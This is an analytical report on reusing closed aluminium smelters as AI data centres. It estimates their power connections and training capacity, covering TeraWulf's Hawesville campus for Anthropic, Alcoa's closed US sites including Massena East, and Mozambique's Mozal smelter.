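The connection does not include electricity, which Big Rivers will buy for TeraWulf from MISO's markets and pass on at cost. Big Rivers has its own power stations, but none of their output will go to the data centre.

TeraWulf must pay for both energy and capacity. Energy is the electricity it uses, priced by the hour. Each morning TeraWulf must estimate its consumption for every hour of the next day, and it bears the cost of any difference from its actual use. Capacity is a commitment from generators to be available when the grid needs them. Big Rivers must secure enough of it to cover the data centre's expected peak, plus transmission losses and a reserve margin, for each season of a planning year that starts in June. TeraWulf must pay for the year's capacity in advance or post security for it. For its other charges, it must post security worth twice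 the highest expected monthly bill.

The tax estimates in the filing imply an average power price of about $55 per MWh, which the filing does not state directly. TeraWulf expects a 3% school tax on its electricity purchases to raise about $7 million a year at full load, and a 6% state sales tax to raise about $14 million. Both figures imply purchases of around $233 million a year. A constant 482 MW load uses 4.2 million MWh a year, which gives the $55 average.

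TeraWulf will pay Big Rivers more than $10 million a year for transmission over the old lines, only about 4% of the implied bill. Extra fees to the two cooperatives start at more than $16 million. Nearly all the rest, close to nine-tenths of the total, is for energy and capacity at market prices. At $55 per MWh, 20 years of electricity would cost about $4.7 billion, more than TeraWulf told the regulator it would spend on the buildings.

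TeraWulf must also pay to keep the connection. Its transmission charges are based on at least 482 MW, even in months when the data centre uses much less. These charges can begin soon after the data centre's peak demand passes 50 MW, so TeraWulf may pay for the full 482 MW while most of the campus is still under construction. From the seventh year, it may ask to reduce its maximum demand. Big Rivers could then resell the unused transmission capacity, and TeraWulf could not get it back without Big Rivers' consent.

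The power contract is also shorter than Anthropic's 20-year lease. Its initial term is 15 years, after which it renews every five years unless a party gives two years' notice. Kentucky law limits this risk by obliging the two cooperatives to serve customers in their territory, but TeraWulf could still face different terms before the lease ends.

### Who loses power first

In a severe shortage, the data centre has to give up its power before homes do. Big Rivers told the attorney general that this customer would be "first in line" to cut its use in such an emergency. Under the contract, however, customers who have accepted interruptible rates are cut first, as long as cutting them would help. After them, the cooperatives may cut TeraWulf before any other customer if MISO declares an Energy Emergency Alert Level 3, its most serious shortage alert.

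They may also cut load to fix local voltage problems, protect the wider system or follow MISO's instructions. TeraWulf's summary suggests that the data centre would be curtailed before all non-interruptible customers in these cases too, but the contract specifies that order only for a Level 3 alert.

By the definitions used earlier, this is firm supply, but TeraWulf would be the first firm customer to lose it. The arrangement suits a data centre better than it would have suited the smelter, where a long power cut could have frozen the metal. A training run can restart from its last saved copy, though the company loses the work done since then and the time its chips stand idle. TeraWulf plans to install backup generators and apply for an air permit for them. It could also build a power station on the site for routine use, but it would need Big Rivers' consent and an amended contract.

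### Why the filing has two figures for IT power

Dividing the 482 MW connection by the 401 MW in the lease gives a PUE of 1.20, which matches Epoch AI's default for hyperscalers.

TeraWulf's filing also contains a lower figure, "approximately 370 MW of compute capacity", which implies a PUE of 1.30. It comes from an answer about costs that Big Rivers filed on 11 June, almost a month before TeraWulf announced the lease, and that TeraWulf repeated in August without updating. In that answer, TeraWulf estimated that the buildings would cost $3.5–4.0 billion, assuming $9.5–10.0 million per megawatt. At that rate, 370 MW would cost only $3.5–3.7 billion, while 401 MW would cost $3.8–4.0 billion. The 370 MW figure is therefore most likely an earlier, more cautious estimate that TeraWulf replaced once it had agreed a design with its tenant.

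The higher figure leaves almost no spare power. The smelter used about 550,000 gallons of water a day. The data centre will circulate a chilled fluid in a closed loop and release the heat through large outdoor fans, with no evaporative cooling towers. This saves water, but dry cooling generally uses more electricity in hot weather, when the peak PUE matters. If the peak were 1.30, 401 MW of IT power would require 521 MW, or 39 MW more than the contract allows. Anthropic would have to run its equipment below full capacity on the hottest days. This might matter only during a large training run, because data centres usually draw well below their capacity.

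### How much training 401 MW could support

The table applies the rate worked out earlier for Nvidia's GB200 systems to the possible figures for Hawesville and to two of the thresholds.

| Case | Facility power (MW) | PUE | IT power (MW) | Operations in three months |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Lease with Anthropic | 482 | 1.20 | 401 | 2.3–2.9 × 10²⁷ |
| TeraWulf's June estimate | 482 | 1.30 | 370 | 2.1–2.7 × 10²⁷ |
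| Epoch AI's default for smaller operators | 482 | 1.40 | 344 | 2.0–2.5 × 10²⁷ |
| The grid limit of 2013 | 338 | 1.20 | 282 | 1.6–2.0 × 10²⁷ |
| Estimated leading run of 2026 | 360 | 1.20 | 300 | 1.7–2.2 × 10²⁷ |
| Estimated leading run of 2027 | 1,200 | 1.20 | 1,000 | 5.7–7.2 × 10²⁷ |

With 401 MW, the campus could hold about 185,000 GB200 GPUs, so it could probably have hosted the GPT-6 Astra run, with capacity left over unless OpenAI used far more than its disclosed minimum of 100,000 GPUs. A run on all 401 MW would perform about five times as many operations as Grok 4's. But the leading run of 2027 is estimated to need more than twice the site's 482 MW for its IT equipment alone, before any cooling. TeraWulf says the lease creates a framework for expansion, but the connection can supply no more than 482 MW without Big Rivers' consent.

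The type of chip could change the estimate considerably. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in July that it was unclear which chips Anthropic would install. Anthropic uses chips from Nvidia, AMD and Google, and there were rumours that it might develop one with Samsung for inference (running a finished model). Google's TPU chips are a reasonable guess. According to ServerNews' *Google выступит поручителем по кредиту TeraWulf при строительстве ЦОД для Anthropic* (2026), a Russian trade report, Anthropic has announced the purchase of a million of them, and TeraWulf is one of the companies providing data centres for that project. The report does not say that any are going to Hawesville.

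401 MW would provide about 317,000 H100-equivalents at the ratio of computing to power in Amazon's New Carlisle campus, or about 473,000 at the ratio in Colossus 2. Chips installed in 2027 or 2028 will probably do more computing per watt than those at either campus, so the figures in the table may be too low.

It is unknown whether Anthropic will train models there. When TeraWulf announced the lease, it described a "purpose-built AI infrastructure campus" and did not mention training. Anthropic could use the site to serve customers, run experiments or do several things at once. If the three buildings are equal in size, each will have about 134 MW of IT power, so a training run as large as the leading ones of 2026 would have to span all three. Companies already train models across several buildings on one campus, but Anthropic would also have to keep its other work elsewhere during the run.

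Timing is a bigger problem. Hawesville has enough power for the estimated leading run of 2026, but the campus will not be complete until 2028. EPRI expects the largest runs to need 1–2 GW of facility power by then, two to four times Hawesville's 482 MW. At the historical growth rate of 2.2 times a year, the power needed for a leading run grows about fivefold in the roughly two years between TeraWulf's purchase and the campus's completion. A developer who wants an idled site for a leading run therefore needs to buy one with enough power for the run expected two years later.

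### Buildings, chips and borrowed money

During the case, the attorney general asked how much of the promised $3.5–4.0 billion investment could later move elsewhere. TeraWulf replied that the sum covered only buildings and permanent infrastructure. The tenant's computing equipment, which could move, would cost about another $10 billion.

On those figures, the equipment makes up 71–74% of the $13.5–14 billion total. The equipment estimate is plausible, since Epoch AI's figure of $26 billion per gigawatt for servers and networks would give $10.4 billion for 401 MW. The equipment's share will probably rise, because Anthropic is likely to replace its chips more than once during a 20-year lease while the buildings stay in use.

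The cost of the site has been rising, however. After the August approval, The Energy Mag's *Kentucky Clears 482 MW AI Power Deal for TeraWulf's Anthropic Campus* put the initial investment at $4.0–4.5 billion. *TeraWulf Plans $5 Billion Bond Sale* (Faisal, 2026), citing a *Financial Times* story, reports that in December TeraWulf was preparing to sell about $5 billion of bonds and add $1 billion of its own money. The $6 billion is meant to cover the three buildings and their power infrastructure, but some of it may be for interest and reserves, since such projects often have to pay lenders before they collect rent. Even if all of it went to construction, the computing equipment would still account for about 63% of the total.

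TeraWulf's own spending is for new buildings and site infrastructure, most of which a developer would also need on an empty field. The old smelter therefore saves TeraWulf only a small part of the total cost. Its main advantage is probably time, because TeraWulf could start from a working 482 MW connection without waiting for a utility to plan and build one. For a company short of chips or capital, an idle smelter would remove one of the smaller obstacles to a large training run.

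Financing has been difficult even with a tenant in place. In early November, TeraWulf's market value was about $5.8 billion, less than it now wants to spend on Hawesville. The company lost about $941 million in the second quarter. Google has agreed to support the project. ServerNews reports that Google is guaranteeing TeraWulf's debt, but 智东西, in a more detailed account, reports that it is guaranteeing Anthropic's lease obligations. If Anthropic stops paying or goes bankrupt, Google can pay the rent and take over as tenant, or in some circumstances pay a fee to end the lease.

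The guarantee for each building starts only when Anthropic begins paying rent on that building's last data hall. It therefore protects lenders against a tenant who fails to pay for a finished building. Before it starts, lenders face the risk that construction runs late or over budget, or that the remaining conditions in the power contract are not met.

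## Alcoa's closed American sites

Alcoa, the largest American aluminium producer, hopes to sell ten sites to data centre developers, as Century did with Hawesville. It identified the sites as possible sales in October 2025 and wants to raise $500 million to $1 billion from them over five years. Bill Oplinger, its chief executive, told a mining conference in early 2026 that Alcoa had always planned to sell. The change was "the advent of AI and the data centers", as Ritenbaugh reports in *Alcoa courts data center industry*. Oplinger expected to complete one sale by the end of June and thought two more could follow quickly.

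Alcoa is working with developers to get as much value as it can from each site, according to its *4Q25 Earnings Conference Call Transcript*. Bell lists some forms this could take, including joint ventures, an upfront payment plus a share of later revenue, and transfers timed to the end of environmental clean-up. Century kept a minority stake in the Hawesville project. A seller can ask for terms like these if its site has something scarce, such as Hawesville's 482 MW connection.

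Only five of the ten sites that Bloomberg Law's *Alcoa Is Close to a Deal to Sell Smelter Site* (2026) calls "former smelter sites" were still aluminium smelters when they closed. Much of the electricity that ran those five has gone elsewhere or was never Alcoa's to sell. The ten sites therefore can't be assumed to have about 4.8 GW between them, as ten sites like Hawesville would.

### What the ten plants made

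The table is based on Bell's history of each site, except for Arkansas, which Bell lists but doesn't describe. Alcoa's best-known operations in that state mined and refined bauxite, the ore of aluminium.

| Site | Main product | Production stopped | Later history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addy (Northwest Alloys), Washington | Magnesium, silicon, ferrosilicon | 2001 | For sale as an industrial site |
| Wenatchee, Washington | Aluminium | 2015 | One potline permanently closed in 2018 |
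| Longview, Washington | Aluminium and cable | Early 2000s | Mainly storage |
| Arkansas | Probably alumina | Unclear | Unclear |
| Point Comfort, Texas | Aluminium at first, then alumina | 2016 | Permanently closed in 2019; demolition under way |
| Sherwin Copano, Texas | None (refinery waste disposal) | Not applicable | Clean-up obligations remain |
| Alcoa, Tennessee | Aluminium | 2010 | Both potlines shut |
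| Badin, North Carolina | Aluminium | 2007 | Demolished by 2012 |
| Massena East, New York | Aluminium | 2014 | Bitcoin mine on part of the site |
| Fort Meade, Florida | Aluminium fluoride | 2001 | Regulated waste site |

Alumina is the white powder that smelters turn into aluminium, and the two are easy to confuse. A refinery extracts alumina from bauxite by dissolving it in hot caustic soda. Refining mostly needs heat, which plants usually get by burning fuel, so an enormous refinery can have a modest grid connection. The Point Comfort refinery could make about 2.3 million tonnes of alumina a year. Someone who mistook that for aluminium and put it into the smelter formula would get an absurd load of about 4,000 MW.

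Point Comfort began as a smelter in 1950 but had long been a refinery when Alcoa shut it. The site now offers 3,000 acres and a deepwater port. Copano is a disposal area for the residue from a neighbouring refinery. Fort Meade made a chemical that smelters use, and a buyer would probably have to take over a multimillion-dollar financial guarantee for the site's closure.

Addy is a less clear case. The plant must have had a sizeable power supply, because ferrosilicon producers use electric furnaces, but the aluminium formula cannot be used to estimate it. The plant has been shut for 25 years.

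A developer could still build a data centre at any of these sites, but at most of them it would need to arrange power much as it would for an empty field.

### Wenatchee, Longview, Badin and Tennessee

The smelter formula can also be used in reverse to find the smelter size needed for each threshold. At 15.5 MWh per tonne, a site needs capacity for roughly 100,000–120,000 tonnes of aluminium a year to support 150 MW of IT power, depending on whether the data centre's PUE is 1.2 or 1.4. It needs 200,000–240,000 tonnes for 300 MW and 680,000–790,000 tonnes for 1,000 MW, which is far above the capacity of any smelter on Alcoa's list.

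Alcoa had a contract for 26% of the output of two hydroelectric projects owned by Chelan Public Utility District, but it still stopped all production at its Wenatchee smelter in 2015. Aluminium prices were weak, and a restart would have needed new capital as well as cheap power. In 2018, three years after the smelter had stopped using the electricity, Alcoa paid $62.4 million under the supply agreement and permanently closed one potline. TeraWulf has also accepted the risk of paying for capacity it doesn't use, through its minimum transmission charges at Hawesville.

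The dams have kept generating since 2015, and Chelan has presumably found other buyers for Alcoa's share of the power. If so, a data centre at Wenatchee would have to compete with those buyers, even if all the power lines to the smelter are intact.

Reynolds Metals, a rival that Alcoa bought in 2000, owned the Longview smelter for most of its nearly 60 years of operation. A company that planned a bulk cargo terminal later leased the land, went bankrupt and gave up the lease in 2021. Alcoa's subsidiary has since proposed demolishing the remaining buildings, including the cable plant and the cast house. What remains at Badin, where Alcoa began operations in 1915, is partly cleaned-up land under state supervision. Neither site has potlines to restart, and a buyer would have to ask the local utility whether any usable grid connection survives.

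The smelter in Alcoa, Tennessee, appears to be the largest of the five. Bell puts its capacity at about 291,000 tonnes a year in 2010, when it shut. The formula gives an average load of 500–530 MW, or 415–443 MW of IT power at a PUE of 1.2, which is more than at Hawesville.

That tonnage is probably too high. The smelter had 328 cells, so each would have had to make 887 tonnes a year. At Intalco, a closed smelter in Washington State, 720 cells made 279,000 tonnes a year, or 388 tonnes each. A cell's output is proportional to the current through it. By Faraday's law, allowing for a loss of about 5%, 887 tonnes a year requires around 320,000 amperes, compared with 140,000 at Intalco. A current of 320,000 amperes is normal in a modern smelter but would be surprising in an old plant that its owner had shut as uneconomic. If Tennessee's cells were only as productive as Intalco's, the plant could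 have made about 127,000 tonnes a year and would have drawn 218–232 MW. The true figure is probably between the two estimates, so the smelter may or may not have passed the 300 MW threshold.

Alcoa owned four dams on the Little Tennessee and Cheoah rivers, with a combined capacity of about 366 MW. Their own high-voltage lines connected them to the smelter. Dams rarely generate at full capacity all year because river flow varies. Alcoa bought the rest of its electricity at a higher price from the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power company. Some of it was surplus or interruptible power.

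The ten sites on offer do not include the dams, so a buyer would get land at the end of large power lines but no claim on the rivers that supplied them. It would also have to negotiate with TVA for a firm supply.

### Massena East and its bitcoin mine

Massena East, on the St. Lawrence River in northern New York, is the site Alcoa has come closest to selling. It is also the only one of the five smelters known to have a large computing load today.

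Alcoa closed one potline there in 2013 and the other two in 2014. The last two could make 84,000 tonnes a year. If all three were the same size, the smelter could make about 126,000 tonnes a year and drew 216–230 MW at full output. That would support 180–192 MW of IT power at a PUE of 1.2, or 154–164 MW at 1.4. Both ranges meet the lowest threshold but are well below the middle one.

The New York Power Authority, a state-owned utility, supplied the electricity from a nearby dam. According to The Energy Mag's *Alcoa Nears Sale of Idled Smelter to NYDIG* (2026), the surviving grid connection and power capacity have made the site attractive again.

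Coinmint, a bitcoin mining company, moved into the old plant in 2017. In its press release *World's Largest Digital Currency Data Center Commences Operations* (2018), Coinmint described a 435 MW site and promised to invest up to $700 million. If the mine really drew 435 MW, it would use nearly twice as much power as the smelter did.

The mine probably draws much less than 435 MW. Baxtel describes that figure as transformer capacity, the most the transformers could handle. The mine has since grown to more than four times its original size, according to New York Almanack's *Officials Clear Path for Controversial Massena Data Center* (2026), but the figure has stayed the same, so it cannot be a measure of how much power the machines use. The actual load is below 435 MW, but the public figures do not narrow it down much further.

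If a utility agreed to supply all 435 MW, that would support 311–363 MW of IT power, enough to pass the middle threshold. But the limits of the transmission lines and the supply contract matter more than transformer capacity, because transformers are comparatively easy to add and industrial plants often install spares in case one fails.

### The sale to NYDIG

In April 2026 Oplinger told Bloomberg that Alcoa was "close to a deal with NYDIG", a bitcoin company, and expected to finish it around the middle of the year. In mid-September Alcoa was still "very close" to selling, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *No Gas, All Hydro, Still Banned* (2026). On 19 October Baxtel reported that Alcoa had agreed to sell portions of the site to a data centre developer for up to $315 million, but the sale may not have closed yet.

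NYDIG seems to be buying land that its own mine already occupies. Coinmint runs the mine through a subsidiary, North Country Colocation Services, which has proposed the new data centre. North Country Now's *Massena resident says class action lawsuit next step*, from October, calls the same plan an expansion by NYDIG. Marcellus Drilling News also says the buyer has been on the site since 2017.

The full $315 million would be a very good price for Alcoa, since one site, or part of one, would bring in between a third and two-thirds of what the company hopes to get for all ten. It would still be a small expense for the proposed 635 MW data centre. The land would cost at most about $0.5 million per megawatt, while Epoch AI estimates that building and equipping an AI data centre costs $38 million per megawatt of IT power.

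### Where 635 MW could come from

If 635 MW is the facility power, the campus would have 454–529 MW of IT power. That is more than Hawesville and at least twice the known minimum for the GPT-6 Astra run. The old connection would not be enough, because 635 MW is nearly three times the smelter's estimated load and 200 MW more than the existing transformers can carry.

The dam probably would not supply all of the campus's power either. New York Almanack puts the campus's 635 MW at roughly 70% of what the dam produces, which implies a total of about 900 MW, presumably for the American half, since the dam spans the border with Canada. Alcoa's other smelter in the town, Massena West, is still running, and the New York Power Authority has agreed to supply it with 240 MW for ten years from April 2026, according to AlCircle's *Alcoa Q3 2025 result*. If both customers relied on the dam, they would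 take 875 MW, or about 96% of its output. The authority would have to take power away from nearly everyone else who uses the dam, which would be hard for a state-owned body to defend. A campus of this size would more realistically buy much of its electricity from the wider grid.

### New York's moratorium

Getting permits is a more immediate obstacle. In July 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul signed an executive order that pauses permits for data centres using 50 MW or more, as Misdary (2026) reports in *Upstate NY crypto mine seeks to become data center*. The pause lasts one year, according to Ashley (2026) in *What does moratorium mean for future of Kenwood data center in Albany?*. Marcellus Drilling News, which covers the gas industry and openly opposes the order, says New York has made it illegal to develop the site. That is an exaggeration, but a buyer would want a lower price for land it cannot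 yet build on.

The order applies to expansions as well as new construction, so the Massena plan almost certainly falls under it. It is less clear whether the order would apply to a miner that replaced its bitcoin machines with AI servers without using more power. Misdary reports a similar uncertainty about Greenidge, a bitcoin mine in the Finger Lakes that wants to become a data centre and has asked for another 200 MW from the grid. The state's environmental agency would not say whether the order covered that request.

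Local politics are also unsettled. In September, after more than an hour of public comment, the Massena town board voted 3–2 against a six-month moratorium of its own. A group from Akwesasne, a neighbouring Mohawk community, leads the opposition. The Mohawk Council of Akwesasne supports reusing industrial land in general but objects to this proposal because it could harm the community's health, land and water (*MCA Opposes Proposed Data Center Development at Former Alcoa East Site*). Massena already has three major federal clean-up sites, mainly because of past aluminium production.

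By 3 December the mood had softened somewhat, according to North Country Now's *Data center proposal finds moderate support*, which describes a decidedly different tone at a special meeting that lasted more than two and a half hours. But the formal review is at an early stage. At the end of November a consultant had only just identified engineering firms to help with it, according to North Country Now's *Massena Planning Board facing further scrutiny after engineering firms identified*.

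If the state lets its pause expire in July 2027 and construction then takes about two years, Massena would be ready in mid-2029. Two years is roughly the time from TeraWulf's purchase of Hawesville to that campus's expected completion. If EPRI's forecast is right, a leading run would by then need more than the full 635 MW.

### Intalco and New Madrid

Alcoa's Intalco smelter is not among the ten because the company had already found someone to take over the site. The plant opened in 1966, stopped production in 2020 and closed permanently in 2023. Its capacity of 279,000 tonnes implies a load of 480–510 MW. That would supply 341–425 MW of IT power across the two PUE values, enough to pass the middle threshold with either one.

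The site is still connected to the grid and zoned for industry. It lacked electricity at a price a smelter could afford, and Alcoa would also have had to spend heavily on a restart. AltaGas, a Canadian energy company, has acquired the right to develop about 1,600 acres there, including the utility and transport infrastructure. A data centre developer would therefore have to negotiate with AltaGas, which may have other uses for the land.

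New Madrid, idle since January 2024, is the most recently closed smelter in the country, though it was never one of these Alcoa properties. It could make about 263,000 tonnes a year, which implies a load of 450–480 MW and 322–400 MW of IT power. On paper, this makes it nearly equivalent to Hawesville.

The smelter's equipment still worked when it shut down. Bell blames the closure mainly on the smelter's power contracts, which had caused trouble for more than a decade. After 2010, the local utility, Ameren Missouri, sought an 11% increase in base rates, while Noranda, then the smelter's owner, asked for cheaper power. Noranda later went bankrupt. Magnitude 7 Metals bought the plant and signed a contract with another supplier, Associated Electric Cooperative, but could not renew it on acceptable terms.

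AI developers can pay more for power than smelters can, so New Madrid and Intalco are better candidates than their failure as smelters suggests. However, an aluminium producer could also buy their power. Century plans to restart idle capacity at its Mt. Holly smelter in South Carolina because the local utility extended its power contract to 2031. New Madrid might make aluminium again with a similar contract, though its owner had announced no plans by February 2026.

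### How much of the old load is left

The table gives the estimated load of the four smelters with a known capacity and the state of their power supply in 2026. Wenatchee is listed without a load. The low end of the IT power range is the lower load divided by a PUE of 1.4, and the high end is the higher load divided by a PUE of 1.2.

| Smelter | Tonnes a year | Former load (MW) | IT power (MW) | Original supply | Position in 2026 |
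|---|---:|---:|---:|---|---|
| Alcoa, Tennessee | 291,000 at most | 500–530 at most | 356–443 at most | Alcoa's dams and TVA | Dams not on offer |
| Intalco | 279,000 | 480–510 | 341–425 | Grid purchases | Connected; no cheap supply |
| New Madrid | 263,000 | 450–480 | 322–400 | Associated Electric Cooperative | Contract not renewed |
| Massena East | 126,000 | 216–230 | 154–192 | New York Power Authority hydropower | Connected; bitcoin mine on site |
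| Wenatchee | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Chelan hydropower | Power probably resold |

These loads are upper estimates of the power a buyer would get with the land. Supply contracts lapse, utilities resell cheap hydropower, and whoever clears a site may remove the substation too. At Massena East, another customer already uses some of the connection.

How easily a buyer can replace the lost supply depends partly on the smelter's location. For Hawesville, Big Rivers can buy electricity in MISO's wholesale market. Tennessee has no comparable market, so a developer there would depend on what TVA was willing to offer. One site could therefore be ready to start a training run years before another with identical power lines.

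### Eastalco and the 2 GW park

A data centre can also be far larger than the smelter it replaces. Alcoa closed its Eastalco smelter in Frederick County, Maryland, in 2010 and sold it in 2021 for $100 million to a joint venture between Quantum Loophole, a data centre developer, and the investment firm TPG. Workers had already cleaned up and levelled the 2,100-acre site, so it was ready to build on. TPG later removed Quantum Loophole from the project. Rockdale, a former smelter in Texas, also sold in 2021, for $240 million.

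The Eastalco site is now a data centre park with a planned capacity of 2 GW, according to AlCircle's *Former Alcoa site in Maryland to be transformed into Rowan's data center*. A smelter would need to make about 1.1 million tonnes of aluminium a year to draw that much power, four times Intalco's capacity. Eastalco was far smaller, so most of the park's electricity must come through new infrastructure, and the old smelter's load is almost irrelevant to what can be built there.

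Rowan Digital Infrastructure, one of the developers there, has raised $2.2 billion for its part of the park. Its first campus, Bauxite I, has four buildings and 300 MW. If the 300 MW is IT power, the campus exactly meets the middle threshold. If it is facility power, the IT equipment gets 214–250 MW, which is below the threshold.

Rowan plans two more campuses in the park. If they use as much power per square foot as Bauxite I, all three campuses will need about 850 MW. Counted as facility power, that would support roughly 600–700 MW of IT equipment, twice what the estimated leading run of 2026 needs. The whole 2 GW park could support 1,430–1,670 MW, enough to pass even the 1,000 MW threshold. But TPG designed the park for several developers, so one company would have to rent most of their buildings to use it for a single run.

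## Mozal and the other very large smelters abroad

Mozal, an aluminium smelter outside Maputo, Mozambique, needed about 940 MW of continuous power (Mining Weekly, 2026), nearly twice the supply at Hawesville. The plant could make 580,000 tonnes a year, according to Argus' *Australia's South32 reviews Mozambique Al operations* (2025). Its main owner, the Australian mining company South32, stopped production on 15 March 2026 because it could not buy enough affordable electricity.

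A supply of 940 MW would support 671 MW of IT power at a PUE of 1.4, or 783 MW at a PUE of 1.2. Both figures are more than twice the 300 MW threshold but well short of 1,000 MW. A data centre of that size would have ranked fourth or fifth among the world's AI campuses in November 2026. It could run about 309,000–361,000 GB200 GPUs, at least three times the minimum that OpenAI disclosed for GPT-6 Astra.

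Mozal's figures also provide a check on the smelter formula. A load of 940 MW for 580,000 tonnes a year equals 14.2 MWh per tonne, less than the 15–16 MWh used for the older American plants. Those higher values would have overstated Mozal's load by 6–13%, so the estimates below for other large modern smelters use 14.2 MWh per tonne.

### Where Mozal's power came from

Mozal got most of its electricity from Hidroeléctrica de Cahora Bassa (HCB), which runs a large dam on the Zambezi river. When HCB could not meet the smelter's demand, the South African state utility Eskom supplied the rest, according to BusinessTech's *Australian mining giant shuts down international operation after failed talks with Eskom* (2026). The dam is in the north-west of Mozambique and the smelter is in the far south. HCB's main line runs to South Africa, and the power returns to Maputo over lines from the South African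 grid. Mozal therefore needed agreements with suppliers in two countries.

It had a contract with both until March 2026. South32 spent six years trying to replace it, in talks with HCB, Eskom and the Mozambican government. In August 2025 South32's vice president of supply wrote to affected parties that the talks were deadlocked and the plant would not be viable under the proposed new tariff (Bloomberg's *Africa's Second-Largest Aluminum Smelter at Risk of Shutdown* (2025)). A drought at Cahora Bassa made a deal harder by reducing the power HCB could offer.

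The same month, South32 (2025) stopped relining its pots, or cells. Linings wear out after some years, so a smelter that stops replacing them loses capacity month by month. South32 confirmed the shutdown in December and stopped buying raw materials. In February 2026 Mozambique's energy minister still promised to do everything required to keep the plant open, but South32's chief executive, Graham Kerr, told Business Day (2026) that the company was "past the point of any new power supply agreement".

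Unlike the closed American smelters, Mozal has a power connection that recently carried almost its full load. South32's *Quarterly Report June 2026* (2026) lists the company's share of production from July 2025 to the shutdown as 248,000 tonnes. South32 owns 63.7% of Mozal, so the whole plant made about 389,000 tonnes in eight and a half months, an annual rate of roughly 550,000. That implies an average load of nearly 900 MW.

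### The cost of keeping it restartable

South32 put the plant on care and maintenance. African Review reports that the company estimated one-off costs of about $60 million, mainly for redundancies and ended contracts, and running costs of about $5 million a year after that. By July 2026 it had recorded $117 million of shutdown costs, nearly twice the one-off estimate, according to allAfrica's *South32 Recorded Costs of 117 Million Dollars As Result of Mozal Shutdown* (2026).

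Miningmx's *South32 waiting for IDC to play hand in Mozal sale* reports that the Industrial Development Corporation (IDC), a South African state lender that owns nearly a third of Mozal, pays $1.55 million a month as its share of the running cost. That would make about $59 million a year for the whole plant, twelve times South32's figure. This total is so close to the one-off shutdown cost of $60 million that the IDC's number may be its share of that cost, spread over the first year.

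If South32's $5 million figure is right, the owners pay only about $5,000 a year per megawatt of the old load to keep the option to restart. That money preserves the plant, but it doesn't reserve water behind a dam or generating capacity at Eskom.

In late October 2026, Mozal still had no new owner or power deal. South32 agreed in July to sell most of its aluminium business to Alcoa for up to $5.6 billion. South32's shareholders approved the deal, which excludes Mozal, on 15 October (Diarra, 2026, *South32 Alcoa Sale Skips Mozambique Smelter*). Kerr had said that it made no sense to keep only Mozal. The most likely buyers want to make metal. The IDC advertised in June for a consultant to study a purchase and a restart, according to Lusa's *South Africa's IDC studies possibility of taking over smelter* (2026). 360 Mozambique reports that Mozambique's president calls the restart a national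 priority.

### Could an AI developer buy the power?

Mozal has 940 MW of proven connection capacity, and a count of its transmission lines from a satellite image would rank it above every closed smelter in the United States. But it has no contracted supply for a load close to that size, so a list based on power contracts would exclude it.

Still, another buyer might be able to get power where a smelter couldn't. South32 always said that it lacked "sufficient and affordable" electricity, but what counts as sufficient and affordable is quite different for a data centre.

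A data centre could afford to pay more for electricity than Mozal could. At an illustrative price of $100 per MWh, the electricity for a tonne of aluminium would cost Mozal about $1,420. Aluminium sold for $3,308 a tonne in August 2026, so electricity alone would take 43% of the revenue, even though war in the Gulf had pushed up the metal's price. A data centre with the same load would pay about $820 million a year for electricity. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, it would cost $25–30 billion to build and equip, or $5–6 billion a year spread over five years. Electricity would add only about 15% to that annual cost.

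Price was also a major reason the talks ended. *South32 to mothball Mozambique smelter in March as power talks collapse* reports Kerr as saying the parties "remained deadlocked on an appropriate electricity price". The August 2025 letter mentioned a proposed new tariff, so at least some power was apparently on offer. A developer who could pay that tariff would remove one obstacle.

Securing enough electricity would be harder than paying for it. Mozal used nearly half of all the electricity in Mozambique, according to ATNews' *South32 to Halt Mozal Aluminium Operations in 2026 Over Power Supply Uncertainty*, and a replacement load of the same size would do the same. A drought can limit hydropower for several seasons, whatever price a developer offers. No developer would leave $17–20 billion of servers and network equipment idle for that long, so Eskom would have to guarantee the full load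 in dry years, and South Africa has itself rationed power recently.

A developer might not need all 940 MW, though. Reaching the 300 MW threshold would take 38–45% of the old load, and reaching the 150 MW threshold about a fifth. A partial contract with Eskom or HCB seems much more plausible than a full one, and it could still put Mozal level with Hawesville. Mozal is therefore not a ready source of 940 MW, but it could plausibly provide a smaller supply if a developer is willing to outbid the smelter.

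### What else a cluster at Mozal would need

Besides securing power, the developer would have to build new data halls and replace the smelter's rectifiers with transformers and switchgear suited to computers. Maputo is hot and humid in summer, so a peak PUE near 1.4 is a safer assumption than 1.2, which favours the lower estimate of 671 MW.

A developer that did not want to rely on the dam or Eskom could build its own gas-fired power station, but not quickly. Makers of large gas turbines began 2026 with order backlogs of two to four years, partly because of demand from data centres, according to JPT, a petroleum engineering magazine.

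Financing might be harder still. The servers and network equipment would cost roughly as much as Mozambique's annual GDP. TeraWulf needed a guarantee from Google to finance a smaller project in Kentucky, and lenders would probably want at least as much security here, along with assurances about chip imports and who could seize the chips. Data connections are a lesser problem, because submarine cables already land at Maputo and a training run on one campus exchanges most of its data within the campus.

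The government would also have to favour a data centre over aluminium smelting. Mozal had a workforce of about 5,000, according to Business Day, and contributed around 3% of GDP. A finished data centre employs far fewer people. If hydropower is scarce, ministers have good reason to give it to homes or to a restarted smelter.

Even if everyone agreed at the end of 2026, a conversion as fast as Hawesville's would finish around the end of 2028. By then, even the full 940 MW would be just below EPRI's forecast range for a leading training run.

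### Other smelters near or above a gigawatt

Several other smelters abroad are at least as large as Mozal, but none of those in the table was completely idle on the date given. All the loads except Mozal's are estimates based on capacity.

| Smelter | Tonnes a year | Full load (MW) | IT power (MW) | Latest status |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Alba, Bahrain | 1,600,000 | 2,590 | 1,850–2,160 | Restarting, November 2026 |
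| Al Taweelah, United Arab Emirates | 1,500,000 | 2,430 | 1,740–2,030 | 75% restored, December 2026 |
| Hillside, South Africa | 720,000 | 1,170 | 830–970 | Running, June 2026 |
| Qatalum, Qatar | 648,000 | 1,050 | 750–880 | About 60% of capacity, April 2026 |
| Tomago, Australia | 590,000 | 960 | 680–800 | Running, December 2025 |
| Mozal, Mozambique | 580,000 | 940 | 670–780 | Idle since March 2026 |

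Hillside, in the South African port of Richards Bay, is the nearest parallel to Mozal. South32 is selling it to Alcoa. Hillside's pricing deal with Eskom expires in 2031, and talks on a replacement were under way when the sale was announced, according to *South32's $5.6bn aluminium sale to Alcoa includes Hillside* (Stoddard, 2026). In *Keeping Aluminum in Allied Hands*, the think tank CSIS recommends a 15-year power contract and cites Mozal as a warning of what could happen without one. Alcoa, which wants to sell closed sites in America, is also buying the property of Bayside, an idled smelter in the same town as Hillside.

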